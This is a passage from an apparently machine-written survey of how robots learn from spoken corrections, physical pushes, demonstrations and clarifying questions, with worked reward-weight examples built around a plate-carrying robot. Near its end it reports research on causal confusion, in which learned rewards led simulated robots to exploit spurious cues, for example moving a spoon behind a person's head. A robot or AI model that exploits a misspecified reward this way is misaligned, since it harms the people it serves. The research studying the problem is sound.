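All these systems have to guess an amount when the sentence doesn't contain one. Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues (2023), in *No, to the Right*, leave the amount to the person's hand. Their system, LILAC, is for someone who steers a robot arm with a joystick. The joystick has two axes, but the arm can move in three directions and rotate in three more. LILAC uses the sentence to decide which movements the two axes control:

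a = B × z

Here z contains the two joystick readings, a is the six-part movement of the gripper, and B is a 6×2 matrix. A network computes B from the person's latest sentence and, where relevant, the positions of the objects. After the person says "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", pushing the stick down brings the gripper to the book. If the book then arrives at the shelf slightly crooked, the person says "tilt down a little bit". The network computes a new B, and pushing left now rotates the gripper. The person decides how far to rotate it, then presses a button to return to the earlier controls.

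To keep the training data small, the researchers had GPT-3 sort sentences by whether their meaning depends on the objects in the scene. The meaning of "to the left" doesn't, so the network ignores the objects when it computes B, and one demonstration of that correction can be enough for every scene. The system learned five tabletop tasks from 50 demonstrations, plus corrections that took less than two hours to record.

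In a study, 12 people completed significantly more tasks with LILAC than with a version that accepted only the first instruction, or with a robot that worked autonomously after learning to imitate the same demonstrations. However, some participants soon abandoned the controls for the overall task and used corrections to move the arm one axis at a time, which is slow. LILAC also interprets each sentence separately from earlier ones, so it can't follow "no, the other way" or "undo that". When people said "rotate" or "tilt", some meant from their own point of view and others from the robot's.

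A joystick user would hardly need to say "slower near the glass", because the size of the movement depends on how far they push the stick. The robot doesn't have to guess from words how much to change its motion, but the person has to steer every delivery.

### Corrections that retrain part of the controller

*Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses corrections so that the robot needs less help later. The robot has two networks. About every four seconds, the high-level policy uses the camera images to choose a short instruction, such as "pick up the bag". The low-level policy turns the instruction into motor commands. When a person interrupts and says "move a bit to the left", their sentence temporarily replaces the high-level policy's choice. The program records the sentence with the images from that moment. It later retrains the high-level policy to choose the same instruction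 in similar situations, and leaves the low-level policy unchanged.

The researchers tested this on a two-armed robot that packed a bag, prepared trail mix and cleaned a plate, with 20 trials for each condition. Before any corrections, the robot never packed all three items into the bag. Spoken corrections raised success by 15 to 50 percentage points, depending on the task and how far through it the robot had to get. After retraining, the robot worked alone and still did 15 to 45 points better than before. It had begun to correct itself, for example by sending the low-level policy an instruction to open the gripper wider before trying again.

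Most of the benefit therefore remained after the person stopped talking, even though the system learned no reward. But the high-level policy can only choose among instructions that the low-level policy can carry out. The researchers had to record demonstrations of corrective movements in advance, and the training data for the bag task alone contained 1,200 different instructions. Even when a person supplied every correction, the robot often failed, which suggests that the low-level policy was the main obstacle.

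A plate-carrying robot trained this way could learn to choose "slower" whenever its camera showed a glass ahead, including on later deliveries. But it would be copying what the person said in similar scenes, and could not work out when a delay is too long to be worth it.

### One sentence for a frozen policy

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which are expensive to retrain for each change in the surroundings. Kwon and colleagues' method, CorrectVLA, leaves such a model's parameters unchanged and adds a small movement to its commands. To find out which failures this addition could repair, the researchers first ran two models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on 90 simulated tasks with instructions that were not in their training data. For each model, one annotator then sorted the failed instructions by type of failure.

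| Failure | What goes wrong | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | The robot misreads a phrase such as "the middle bowl" | 47% | 50% |
| Perception failure | It takes the wrong object, such as a can instead of the milk | 25% | 22% |
| Execution misalignment | It reaches the right object but moves too far, too little or too weakly | 23% | 22% |
| Multi-step planning | It finishes one step and abandons the next | 5% | 7% |

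Execution misalignment is the only type of error in which just the size of the movement is wrong. A short addition to the commands can lower a gripper by a few more centimetres, but it can't make the robot choose the other bowl. By this count, more than 70% of the failing instructions involved errors that such an addition could not fix, whatever the correction said.

For the remaining failures, a person watches a video of one attempt and writes a correction. A language model, GPT-5 mini, extracts a direction, a size and a time window from it. The correction can act on seven quantities: three directions of movement, three rotations and the gripper. The program adds

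δ(t) = w × φ(t)

to the relevant command. The weight w is 0.3 to 0.5 of the controller's largest step for "slightly", 0.5 to 0.8 for "more" and 0.8 to 1 for "much", with a minus sign for the opposite direction. The function φ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 within the time window. After that, the model continues on its own. The aim is only to bring the robot to a state from which the model can finish the task.

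Before testing on a real arm, the researchers moved the robot's base, which made the model miss its grasps. In each of two tests with a familiar object, corrections raised success from 10 of 30 attempts to all 30. With a new object, success rose from 2 to 24 of 30. For each failing series of ten attempts, a person spent 40 to 80 seconds writing one correction, which the robot reused throughout the series. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes failed in all 30 attempts with or without a correction, because the model never got past the first step.

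In simulation, the corrections recovered 65 of 139 failures on tasks from the training data and 33 of 328 on new tasks. They worked best when the robot failed in the same way each time. For example, one sentence fixed 9 of 10 failures at putting a bowl in a drawer. Corrections did worst on closing the top drawer, where each failure was different.

These simulation figures count only attempts that had already failed, and a correction can also spoil attempts that would have succeeded. If p is the original failure rate, ρ the share of failures that the correction repairs, and β the share of successes that it breaks, the overall change in the success rate is

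Δ = pρ − (1 − p)β

On a task with a mug and a microwave, the researchers replayed the correction in all 50 attempts. It repaired 5 of 9 failures but broke 8 of 41 successes, so the success rate fell from 82% to 76%. Users would need to know that an attempt is going wrong before applying the correction. The tests on the real arm don't have this problem, since the robot used the correction in every attempt.

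Some of the simulated attempts might also have succeeded if the robot had simply tried again, which the researchers didn't test. But when GPT-5 mini watched the same videos and wrote its own corrections, it recovered none of the failures in up to ten tries, which makes luck a less likely explanation for the human results. The researchers think people are better at judging how large a miss was and when it happened. A newer model may not close the gap by itself. The researchers cite an evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot and often understood the task, but still misjudged lift heights, approach angles and timing. However, the researchers wrote all the human corrections themselves, so it isn't clear how well ordinary users would judge these amounts.

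CorrectVLA has no command for speed. To slow the plate, someone would have to write "move back a little from 2 to 3 seconds", which would subtract from the forward motion during that second. This works only if the robot reaches the glass at the same time in each attempt. If someone moves the glass further along the table, the robot will slow down beside an empty spot and then pass the glass at its usual speed.

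### Storing corrections for reuse

Some systems store what people tell them so that people don't have to keep repeating the same corrections. *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) presents DROC, in which language models plan the steps of a task and write the code for each one. When a person corrects the robot, a language model first classifies the correction as being about the plan or about a movement. For example, if the robot has to put scissors in a closed drawer and reaches for the scissors first, "You should open the drawer first" leads to a new plan. If the gripper is missing the drawer handle, "Move a little bit to the right" leads to new code for that movement, with "a little bit" scaled to the size of the object.

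After the step succeeds, the language model summarizes what may be useful later. It might store a general rule (the robot can hold only one thing at a time), a preference (the user likes milk better than coke), or a number (how far to pull the drawer). For a new task, the program retrieves entries from similar tasks and, where appearance matters, compares images of the objects. A correction for one drawer handle can then help with a similar-looking one, even if that drawer is in a different position.

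DROC needed half as many corrections in the first round as a system that wrote robot code without this memory, and few or none after two rounds. *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (Christie, Dai and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea with MEMO, which stores people's corrections together with code that worked, and groups related entries so that the robot can build new skills from old ones. Without further help, MEMO succeeded more often on new tasks than systems that retrieved only the relevant feedback.

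For the plate robot, a stored note such as "the user wants the plate to pass glasses slowly" would also apply to the next glass. But a note based on a misread sentence can affect later tasks, as changed weights can. A note in plain words is at least easier to find and delete than a wrong parameter in a network.

### Editing a trajectory or learning a reward

E scores 0.74 and A scores 0.9 under the plate robot's weights, so by that measure the edit made the trajectory worse. The robot will plan A again on the next delivery, and the person will have to repeat both requests.

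A stored edit would save them the trouble, but it wouldn't record the trade-off between speed and delay. Suppose the next counter has glasses all along it, and lowering the speed near them by 0.5 costs 0.6 in promptness. With the weights (−1, 0.5, 1), the person would gain 0.5 and lose 0.6, so they would rather have the plate sooner. A robot with a stored edit that always slows it down near glasses would deliver the plate late. A robot that learned a weight of −0.67 from "slower near the glass", as in the earlier regression, values the lower speed at only 0.33 and correctly doesn't slow down.

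The learned weight can also lead the robot to the wrong choice. If the penalty for the delay is 0.4 instead of 0.6, the person would prefer the robot to slow down, but a weight of −0.67 still isn't low enough to make it do that. The stored edit does better in this case. A reward lets the robot weigh speed against delay in places the person has never mentioned, but one sentence from the person may not give it the right weights.

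Edits are more attractive when the person is watching anyway. They take effect within seconds, whereas Text2Reward and ROSETTA have to train a new policy after each comment. They are also easy to check or reverse. OVITA's users can compare the old and new trajectories before the robot moves, and BRIDGE's users can say "Undo that". The program also doesn't need a model of how the person chooses, such as Bradley–Terry, or a rule for whether a polite request means a weak preference, because the person can see the result and ask again. An edit that disappears afterwards also suits a temporary request, such as slowing down only because a child is running past.

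An edit can also become evidence about the reward. If the person watches E and is satisfied, the program has two real trajectories, A and E, and there is good reason to think the person prefers E. The features of E differ from those of A by (−0.4, 0, −0.16). Adding this difference to the weights, as Bajcsy and colleagues do after a push, changes them from (0, 0.5, 1) to (−0.4, 0.5, 0.84). B now scores 0.484, E 0.478 and A 0.452, so the robot would choose B on the next delivery without another request. The weight on promptness has also fallen, although the person never said that promptness mattered less to them. But unlike the imagined trajectories of Yang and colleagues, E includes the delay caused by slowing down, and the person accepted it.

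## Resolving ambiguous wording with motion, demonstrations and questions

The instruction "go slower near the glass" is ambiguous. There may be two glasses on the counter. "Near" could mean ten centimetres or half a metre, and "slower" could mean slightly slower or at half the speed. The person also hasn't said how late the robot may deliver the plate, or whether the request applies only to this delivery or to all later ones too. A robot can get some of these details from a push that accompanies the instruction, from a demonstration, or by asking.

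### What a sentence leaves open

Robotics papers often use "ambiguous", "vague" and "uncertain" interchangeably. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sun, Weber and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate definitions. An instruction is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct interpretations, and vague if one of its words has no sharp boundary. Uncertainty means that the robot lacks information, for example because it can't see the object. In a room with several tables, "Move closer to the table" is both ambiguous and vague, because it doesn't specify which table or how close.

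The correction "Slower near the glass" raises several problems, each needing a different remedy. To work out which glass the person means, the robot only has to choose from a short list. To interpret "slower", it needs a number. If a pot hides the glass, the robot has to move its camera, however clearly the person speaks. The person also didn't mention how much delay is acceptable or how long the request applies, and a robot that checks the sentence only for unclear words would miss these omissions.

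Ding, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection*, built a dataset of 22,081 instructions about 703 scanned indoor scenes. Three annotators judged each instruction, and the researchers kept only those on which all three agreed. Of the 11,601 ambiguous instructions, 46% named an object type that occurred more than once in the scene ("the cup"), 20% had an unclear action ("deal with the cup"), 19% had a loose adjective ("the large chair"), and 15% depended on the speaker's viewpoint ("to the left of"). These shares don't show how often people speak this way, because the researchers had a language model write about a third of the instructions to be ambiguous. Current language models for 3D scenes did poorly at distinguishing ambiguous instructions from clear ones.

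Ding and colleagues' definition of ambiguity deliberately excludes vagueness that wouldn't force the robot to make dangerous guesses. In a kitchen with one glass, "slower near the glass" would probably count as unambiguous, even though it doesn't specify how much slower. A robot that passed this test perfectly could still move the plate at the wrong speed.

A robot also shouldn't ask about every detail an instruction leaves out. *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of ambiguous kitchen tasks, sorts its tasks by how the robot should respond. If someone asks for toasted bread without mentioning the toaster, the robot should use common sense to infer that it needs the toaster. Similarly, a robot that hears "slower near the glass" should know without asking that it shouldn't stop there for an hour.

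How long a request should apply is harder to infer. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) presents a system in which language models turn spoken preferences into context-specific rules, then turn those rules into preference values for the current scene. A plate robot could use such a rule to slow down near glasses only while children are in the kitchen. In the user study, people stated preferences for five photographed rooms and judged the resulting rules and explanations. The researchers tested the robot's behaviour separately, so participants never saw whether a rule made a robot move as they wanted.

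### Combining a push with a sentence

Suppose the person says "slower here" while holding the arm back as it passes the glass. The robot can measure the size of the push, but the push also delays the plate, and the robot can't tell from the push alone whether the person wanted that delay. The words make clear that the person wants to change the speed, but not by how much. QuickLAP, a method that Abi Nader and colleagues developed for steering corrections, combines both kinds of evidence.

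The program first computes how the push changed the features. If the push turns trajectory A into B, the change ΔΦ is (−0.5, 0, −0.2), meaning less speed near the glass, the same clearance, and a later arrival. The program then calls a language model (GPT-4o) twice, including the person's words and the feature changes in both prompts.

The first call produces an attention mask r, with a 1 for each feature that the person's words are about and a 0 for the others. The prompt includes a warning that a feature may be irrelevant even if the push changed it a lot. For "slower here", the mask should be (1, 0, 0). The second call also includes the current reward weights. For each feature, it produces a proposed shift μ in the weight and a confidence m between 0 and 1.

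The program treats the push as noisy evidence about the true weights θ:

P(push | θ) ∝ exp(θ·ΔΦ − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

Here ξ_R is the trajectory the robot planned and ξ_H is the trajectory after the push. The last term reflects people's reluctance to push hard. It doesn't depend on θ, so it doesn't affect which weights the program chooses.

The sentence and the prior are both bell curves, one pair for each feature:

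μ ~ N(θ − θ_old, σ²), where σ² = k²(1 − m)² / (m + ε)²

θ ~ N(θ_old, 1/Λ), where Λ = 1 / [α(r + ε′)]

The first line treats the language model's shift as a noisy measurement of the gap between the person's weight and the robot's current one. High confidence makes the variance σ² small, so the program relies more on that measurement. The second line is the prior, which keeps each weight near its old value. Its precision Λ, the inverse of its variance, is low for features in the mask and very high for all others. The constants k and α set the scales, and ε and ε′ are small numbers that prevent division by zero.

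Multiplying the three terms and finding the most probable weight gives a formula that the program can compute immediately:

θ_new = θ_old + (σ²ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

If the language model's estimate is nearly certain, σ² is close to 0 and the weight changes by μ. If the estimate is very uncertain, σ² is very large and the weight changes by ΔΦ/Λ, the update Bajcsy and colleagues used for pushes alone.

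In the plate example, let Λ be 1 for features in the mask. Suppose that a clear sentence, such as "go slower near the glass", leads to a shift of −0.8 with a variance of 0.25. The change in the weight on speed is then

(0.25 × (−0.5) − 0.8) / (1 × 0.25 + 1) = −0.74

Suppose a vague sentence, such as "careful", has a shift of −0.2 and a variance of 4. The change is then (4 × (−0.5) − 0.2) / 5 = −0.44. With the value of k from the driving experiments, these variances correspond to confidences of about 0.71 and 0.38.

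| Feedback | New weights | Reward of A | Reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push alone | (−0.5, 0.5, 0.8) | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Push and clear sentence | (−0.74, 0.5, 1.0) | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Push and vague sentence | (−0.44, 0.5, 1.0) | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The robot chooses B in all three cases, but the push alone also lowers the weight on promptness to 0.8. As in the earlier example of levelling the plate by hand, repeated pushes like this could lead the robot to take detours that aren't worth the delay. With the mask and the ε′ of one millionth used in the experiments, Λ is a million for every feature outside the mask, so the weight on promptness would move by less than a millionth.

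The vague sentence protects the weight on promptness, but it also moves the weight on speed by less than the push alone would, because in the formula a cautious shift of −0.2 counts as evidence for a small change. The weight on speed still has to fall a long way. The person weighs speed and promptness equally, in opposite directions, so the ratio of the two weights should be −1. The robot's ratio is −0.63 after the push alone and −0.44 after the push with the vague sentence, so with the sentence it will accept less delay in order to pass the glass slowly.

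Confidence also determines whether the robot follows the push or the words when they disagree. Suppose the person says "slower" but accidentally speeds the arm up by 0.5. The weight on speed still falls by 0.54 with the clear sentence, but it rises by 0.36 with the vague one, so the robot learns to move faster.

In this implementation, words can only adjust the weights of features that the push also changed. To keep the updates stable, the program caps the shift in each feature's weight at five times how much the push changed that feature. If the person only slows the arm but says "stay farther away too", the push hasn't changed clearance, so the cap is zero and the weight on clearance stays the same. For the same reason, the program can't learn from a sentence without a push, and Abi Nader and colleagues leave such corrections to future work.

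The calculation may also count some evidence twice. The language model receives the feature changes before it proposes a shift, and the formula then adds those changes again as if they were independent of the proposal. If the model simply repeated the push in its answer, the formula would count that answer as separate evidence.

### Testing QuickLAP

The first experiments used simulated users with known reward weights. In one task, a robot arm carried an object to a goal, with an obstacle on the direct path. Avoiding the obstacle meant temporarily moving away from the goal, so a user's push on the arm could look like a sign that reaching the goal mattered less. In the other task, a car drove past traffic cones and, in some versions, puddles and other cars. The simulated user corrected the car when it came too close to a cone and said one of six phrases, from "Be careful" to "Steer clear of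 the cone".

To measure the error, the researchers scaled the learned and true weights to the same length, took the squared distance between them and divided it by the number of features. The table compares QuickLAP with learning from pushes alone and with a version that used only the mask and ignored the language model's shift.

| Task | Push alone | Push with mask | QuickLAP | Reduction from push alone |
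|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 0.102 | 0.100 | 0.044 | 56% |
| Car: cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 | 70% |
| Car: cone, puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 | 87% |
| Car: cone, puddle, another car | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 | 23% |
| Car: four lanes, several of each | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 | 35% |

According to its abstract, QuickLAP reduces the error by over 70% in both tasks, compared with pushes alone and with simpler combinations. The detailed results don't support such a broad claim. Compared with pushes alone, the reduction reaches 70% only in the two simplest driving scenarios and averages 59% over all four. Compared with the mask-only version, it exceeds 70% only in the scenario with a cone and a puddle. The reported margin of error there is ±0.109, more than the average error itself, so the result must have depended heavily on the phrase. The benefit was much smaller in the busier scenarios,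 which are more like real traffic.

The mask made almost no difference on the arm, which is surprising given how much it helps in the plate example. The pushes probably changed the right weight too little, so preventing changes to the other weights didn't bring the estimate much closer to the true weights. The language model's shift closed most of the remaining gap.

Vague phrases helped too. Averaged over the driving scenarios, the error was 0.514 with pushes alone, 0.277 with "Be careful" and 0.167 with "Steer clear of the cone". "Be careful" doesn't mention cones, but the feature changes given to the language model showed that the car had just moved away from one.

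A version called Language Only used the language model's shift but left the push out of the final formula. Its error was close to the full method's, both on the arm (0.043 versus 0.044) and in the driving tasks. But the language model still received the feature changes caused by the push, so this version didn't work from language alone, and its results don't show that the push is unnecessary. In a stricter test, described in an appendix, the language model received only the words. The error rose considerably in both tasks because the model couldn't connect phrases such as "Careful!" to a particular feature.

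Language Only had a second advantage in simulation because the phrases were all about avoiding the cone, which corresponded to one of the robot's features. But when 15 non-experts in a study corrected a simulated car with a steering wheel and their voice, they often said things like "move to the right lane". The robot has no feature for the right lane, and the driver might want to be there because of a cone, a puddle or another car. In such cases the language model's confidence should be low, so QuickLAP relies more on the steering, which Language Only can't do.

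In that study, QuickLAP learned weights with significantly lower error than Language Only (p = 0.015) or steering alone (p = 0.040). Participants also ranked it above both (p = 0.048 and p = 0.022). They found it more understandable and more collaborative than steering alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable. One participant said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle, and QuickLAP avoided learning the wrong preference from the steering. Another pronounced "cone" as "coin", and the language model interpreted the word correctly because the scene contained a cone and no coin.

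An earlier pilot study with 12 experts and a robot arm had found no such advantage over Language Only. The experts presumably knew the robot's features and chose their words accordingly. The non-expert result is therefore more relevant to household robots, although the participants were reproducing driving that the researchers had shown them rather than expressing their own preferences.

Each correction took roughly three to six seconds to process, including recording and transcribing the speech. By then the plate may be past the glass, but the new weights will still apply to the next delivery. They will apply even if the person wanted the robot to slow down only once, because the method doesn't represent how long a request should last. It also can't determine which of two glasses the person meant unless each glass has its own feature.

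### Completing instructions with demonstrations

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a demonstration to supply what a sentence leaves out, and uses the sentence to identify which parts of the demonstration matter. IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrated behaviour.

The robot hands a coffee mug to a person at a table with a laptop on it. A neural network computes the reward directly from 19 numbers for the gripper's position and rotation, the positions of the person and the laptop, and the height of the table, so nobody has to define features such as clearance. The network also receives an embedding of the instruction, which lets a single network learn many preferences and respond to new sentences after training.

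A network with so much freedom easily learns accidental patterns, like the robot that avoids a fruit bowl because it stood beside the glass in every example. To prevent this, a language model reads the instruction and marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant (m = 1) or irrelevant (m = 0). For "Stay away from the laptop", only the positions of the gripper and the laptop should be relevant. Training then adds a masking loss to the usual loss for fitting the demonstrations:

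L_mask = Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) × |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

L_total = L_IRL + λ × L_mask

Here r(s | ℓ) is the reward of state s under instruction ℓ, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same state with random noise added to its jth number. L_IRL is small when the demonstrated trajectories are probable under the reward, with probability calculated by the same exponential formula as in FLEX. The masking loss is zero if the reward stays the same when an irrelevant number changes. If moving an irrelevant laptop changes the reward of a state by 0.05, the total loss rises by 0.5 with λ = 10, the value used in the simulations. Training therefore strongly pushes the network to ignore the laptop.

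Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero before they reach the network would be simpler, but the language model sometimes marks a relevant number as irrelevant, and the network then can't recover it. With the masking loss, the network can still use that number if the demonstrations provide enough evidence that it matters. In simulation, zeroing worked well with perfect masks but poorly with masks from the language model, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. Masked IRL remained reliable with both kinds of mask.

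The simulated users could want the mug close to or far from the table, the laptop, the person or the person's face, and could also care about its orientation. The researchers measured how often the learned reward ranked the better of two trajectories higher. A network that received the instruction but had no masking loss needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match Masked IRL, and the zeroing method needed up to 33% more. On a real arm, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, the researchers used each learned reward to choose a trajectory and compared it with the best one available. Masked IRL had a 45% smaller shortfall in true reward than the network without masking when it used the language model's masks, and a 59% smaller one with perfect masks.

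All this assumes the instruction is clear. If someone says only "Stay away", the language model can't determine which numbers to mark. The program first uses another language model (GPT-5) to complete the instruction. The prompt includes the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. The shortest path shows what the robot would do if the person had no preferences, so the model can infer preferences from how the demonstration differs. If the demonstration bends around the laptop, the completed instruction is "Stay away from the laptop". If it bends around both the laptop and the person, the model can return an instruction for each.

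Hwang and colleagues tested this on instructions that lacked either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). The language model produced the intended meaning 76.4% of the time. It gave an average of 1.12 answers for each instruction, so it rarely improved its chances by listing several. Completing the instructions also led to better masks:

| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
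| Ambiguous | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Completed by the language model | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Clear from the start | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

Precision is the share of numbers marked relevant that were relevant, recall is the share of relevant numbers that the mask included, and F1 combines the two. Given only "Stay away", the language model marked nearly everything that could matter, so almost half of the numbers it marked were irrelevant. Adding the demonstration let it exclude more. On new preferences, the full method picked the better trajectory 21.4% more often than a network trained on the vague wording without masks. The test was fairly simple, with one active preference at a time and three possible objects. The researchers also trained on the most accurate of five rounds of completed instructions.

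A demonstration could settle which glass the person means in the same way. If the person guides the plate around the wine glass but straight past a plastic cup, "careful with the glass" clearly refers to the wine glass. If a water glass stands beside the wine glass, the path avoids both and doesn't show which one the person meant. No demonstration could teach the network to prefer "slower" motion, because the state's 19 numbers include positions but no speeds, so the reward for a state can't depend on how fast the gripper is moving. Someone would have to add speed to the state first.

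An instruction can also be clear but incomplete. *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* (Shipps, 2026), an article on the project, reports that Hwang, the lead researcher, expects the method to help with crucial things that people don't mention, such as a laptop in the way of a robot fetching a snack. Masking could work against this. If someone demonstrates a path that avoids the laptop but says only "Stay close to the table", the instruction is clear, and a correct mask marks the laptop as irrelevant. The masking loss then trains the network to ignore the laptop, even though the person took care to avoid it. QuickLAP's mask carries a similar risk, because a person who pushes the arm for two reasons may mention only one.

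### Asking the person

If neither motion nor context resolves the ambiguity, the robot can ask a question. Questions about objects are the easiest, because there is a list of possible answers. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) uses a vision-language model to list the visible attributes of each candidate object. The program then asks about an attribute that separates the candidates well and is easy for the person to judge, and repeats this until one object remains. For example, if one glass is red and the other is clear, one question about colour is enough.

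Every question interrupts the person, so a robot that asks too often is a nuisance even if it always gets things right. *PACT* (2026) proposes a score that takes this into account:

U = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

A robot that never asks and is right 60% of the time scores 0.6. A robot that is always right scores 0.5 if it asks at every step and 0.67 if it asks at every second step. The score counts all mistakes equally, which doesn't suit the plate robot, because a broken glass is much worse than a late plate. A question that prevents a breakage is therefore worth more than its effect on the score.

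Questions about preferences are harder because the robot must first identify what information it lacks. Peng and colleagues had a program ask when a language model was uncertain which preference explained a demonstration. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for gaps in the demonstrations. When people pay attention to a feature, its value tends to be similar in every demonstration. Suppose a person's three demonstrated deliveries have clearances of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2 and speeds near the glass of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. The clearances hardly vary, so the person was probably controlling them. The speeds vary widely, which could mean that the person doesn't care about speed or was too busy controlling the clearance to control speed as well.

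The demonstrations alone can't separate these explanations. The researchers assume that people produce a trajectory τ with probability

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢΦᵢ(τ))

where βᵢ is the attention that the person paid to feature i. Attention and reward weight appear only as a product. A weight of 0 with full attention therefore gives exactly the same behaviour as a weight of −1 with no attention. To decide which features to ask about, the program compares each feature's variance with the variances it finds in simulations where the demonstrator did or did not control that feature. A language model removes features that are irrelevant to the task. The robot then tells the person, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and requests new demonstrations.

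In a study with a real arm, 12 people gave new demonstrations under three conditions. On a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the problem feature. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance, and by 0.016 when it showed its current behaviour. People who only watched the robot often misjudged which feature was the problem. The improvement also depended on giving the named feature more weight in the new demonstrations, on the assumption that people had concentrated on it. Without this adjustment, the reward got worse by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. Participants didn't find the guided demonstrations less work, and only five of the 12 preferred them.

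If someone has had trouble demonstrating a feature, asking for another demonstration may not be the best solution. In a second study, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, had the robot show two trajectories and ask which was better. Before asking anything, the program uses information about gaps in the demonstrations to correct its estimates of the feature weights. It keeps its estimates for features the person demonstrated well. For neglected features, it discards its estimates and treats all weights as equally plausible, and for irrelevant ones it assumes a weight near zero. Ordinary methods keep the misleading estimates and use their first questions to correct them.

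The program then chooses the question with the highest information gain, which is the expected fall in its uncertainty about the reward. Suppose the plate robot knows the other two weights and assigns equal probability to 0 and −1 for the weight on speed. Asked to compare A and B, a reliable person would choose A if the weight is 0 and B if it is −1, so the answer would reveal the weight. Asking about B and D would be useless, because both pass the glass at the same speed and the person would prefer B either way.

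In the second use, the robot tells the person before each question which feature it is unsure about, and asks them to focus on that feature when they compare the two trajectories.

In simulations of an arm carrying a utensil or a cup of coffee, correcting the beliefs improved the reward by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with the standard method. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. Twelve people then answered ten questions for each of two tasks in all four conditions, with and without corrected beliefs and with and without explanations. Correcting the beliefs and adding explanations each significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and each helped more when combined with the other. The effects were very large (partial η² of 0.92 and 0.87, where values above 0.14 are usually considered large). The explanations also made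 the questions easier to answer and reduced the perceived workload (p = 0.002 for both).

These results show how useful a question about the right feature can be, but in the user study the program was given the missing feature. A robot at home would have to infer it and would sometimes ask about the wrong one. The researchers also told participants which preferences to have, such as keeping the mug upright and away from the laptop. Answering questions was much less physically demanding than guiding the arm had been in the earlier study (3.8 against 31.7 on a 100-point scale). Overall workload was also lower (17.4 against 24.2), but not significantly.

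Directing people's attention also has a drawback. Suppose someone only mildly dislikes speed near the glass, with a weight of −0.2. If they compared every feature, they would choose A, which scores 0.74 against 0.64 for B. If the robot asks them to focus on speed near the glass, they will choose B. The robot then learns that they prefer less speed there, but not that an earlier arrival matters more to them. In the simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped with the first few questions, but the learned reward then got worse because the answers contained nothing about how to balance that feature against the others. Real people may not ignore the other features completely, as the simulated users did, which may be why explanations still helped the participants after ten questions. Some participants noticed the problem. One wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature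 over the rest, and another preferred to do the balancing without guidance. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus again once the robot has learned about the missing feature, but they haven't yet tested when to do so or whether changing the instructions would confuse people.

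## Adding reasons and named criteria to pairwise comparisons

A pairwise label compares two trajectories as a whole, so it doesn't identify which difference mattered to the person. In the plate example, someone might answer "B is better" because they dislike speed near the glass or because they want the plate to arrive later. A single answer is also unreliable. If the reward difference is only 0.3 and β = 1, the person picks B 57% of the time.

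Repeating the question makes the answer more reliable but no less ambiguous. Suppose a second person has the weights (0, 0.5, −1.5). They don't mind speed near the glass, and they want the plate late because they are still clearing the table. B is also worth 0.3 more than A to them, so they too pick B 57% of the time. A program could ask both people about A and B a thousand times and still be unable to tell them apart. This matters because a robot with the second person's weights chooses C, which the first person likes least.

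Comparing B with D would distinguish the two people. Both trajectories pass the glass at the same speed, but the first person prefers B by 0.4 and the second prefers D by 0.6. Pairwise labels can therefore reveal the cause of a preference if the program shows pairs in which the features vary separately, but not if two features change together in every pair, for example if every trajectory that slows down near the glass also arrives late.

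### High accuracy for the wrong reason

Causal confusion occurs when a model relies on something that merely accompanies the true cause. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. A program trained on it can learn to run to the right rather than to get the coin.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied the problem in three simulated robot tasks. For each task they trained a neural-network reward on 52,326 pairwise labels, which a program produced from a known true reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

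| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The reward network learned that the spoon should be as far as possible in that direction, when it could have learned that the spoon should be close to the mouth. Both rules give the same answer until the spoon reaches the mouth. After that, the robot could get more reward by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

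The accuracy figures didn't show this, because the test pairs contained the same coincidence as the training pairs. The fault appeared only when the robot searched for the highest-scoring behaviour and left the range of its training data. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast, because high joint speeds had been slightly correlated with high reward. All three learned rewards scored these failed policies above the successful ones.

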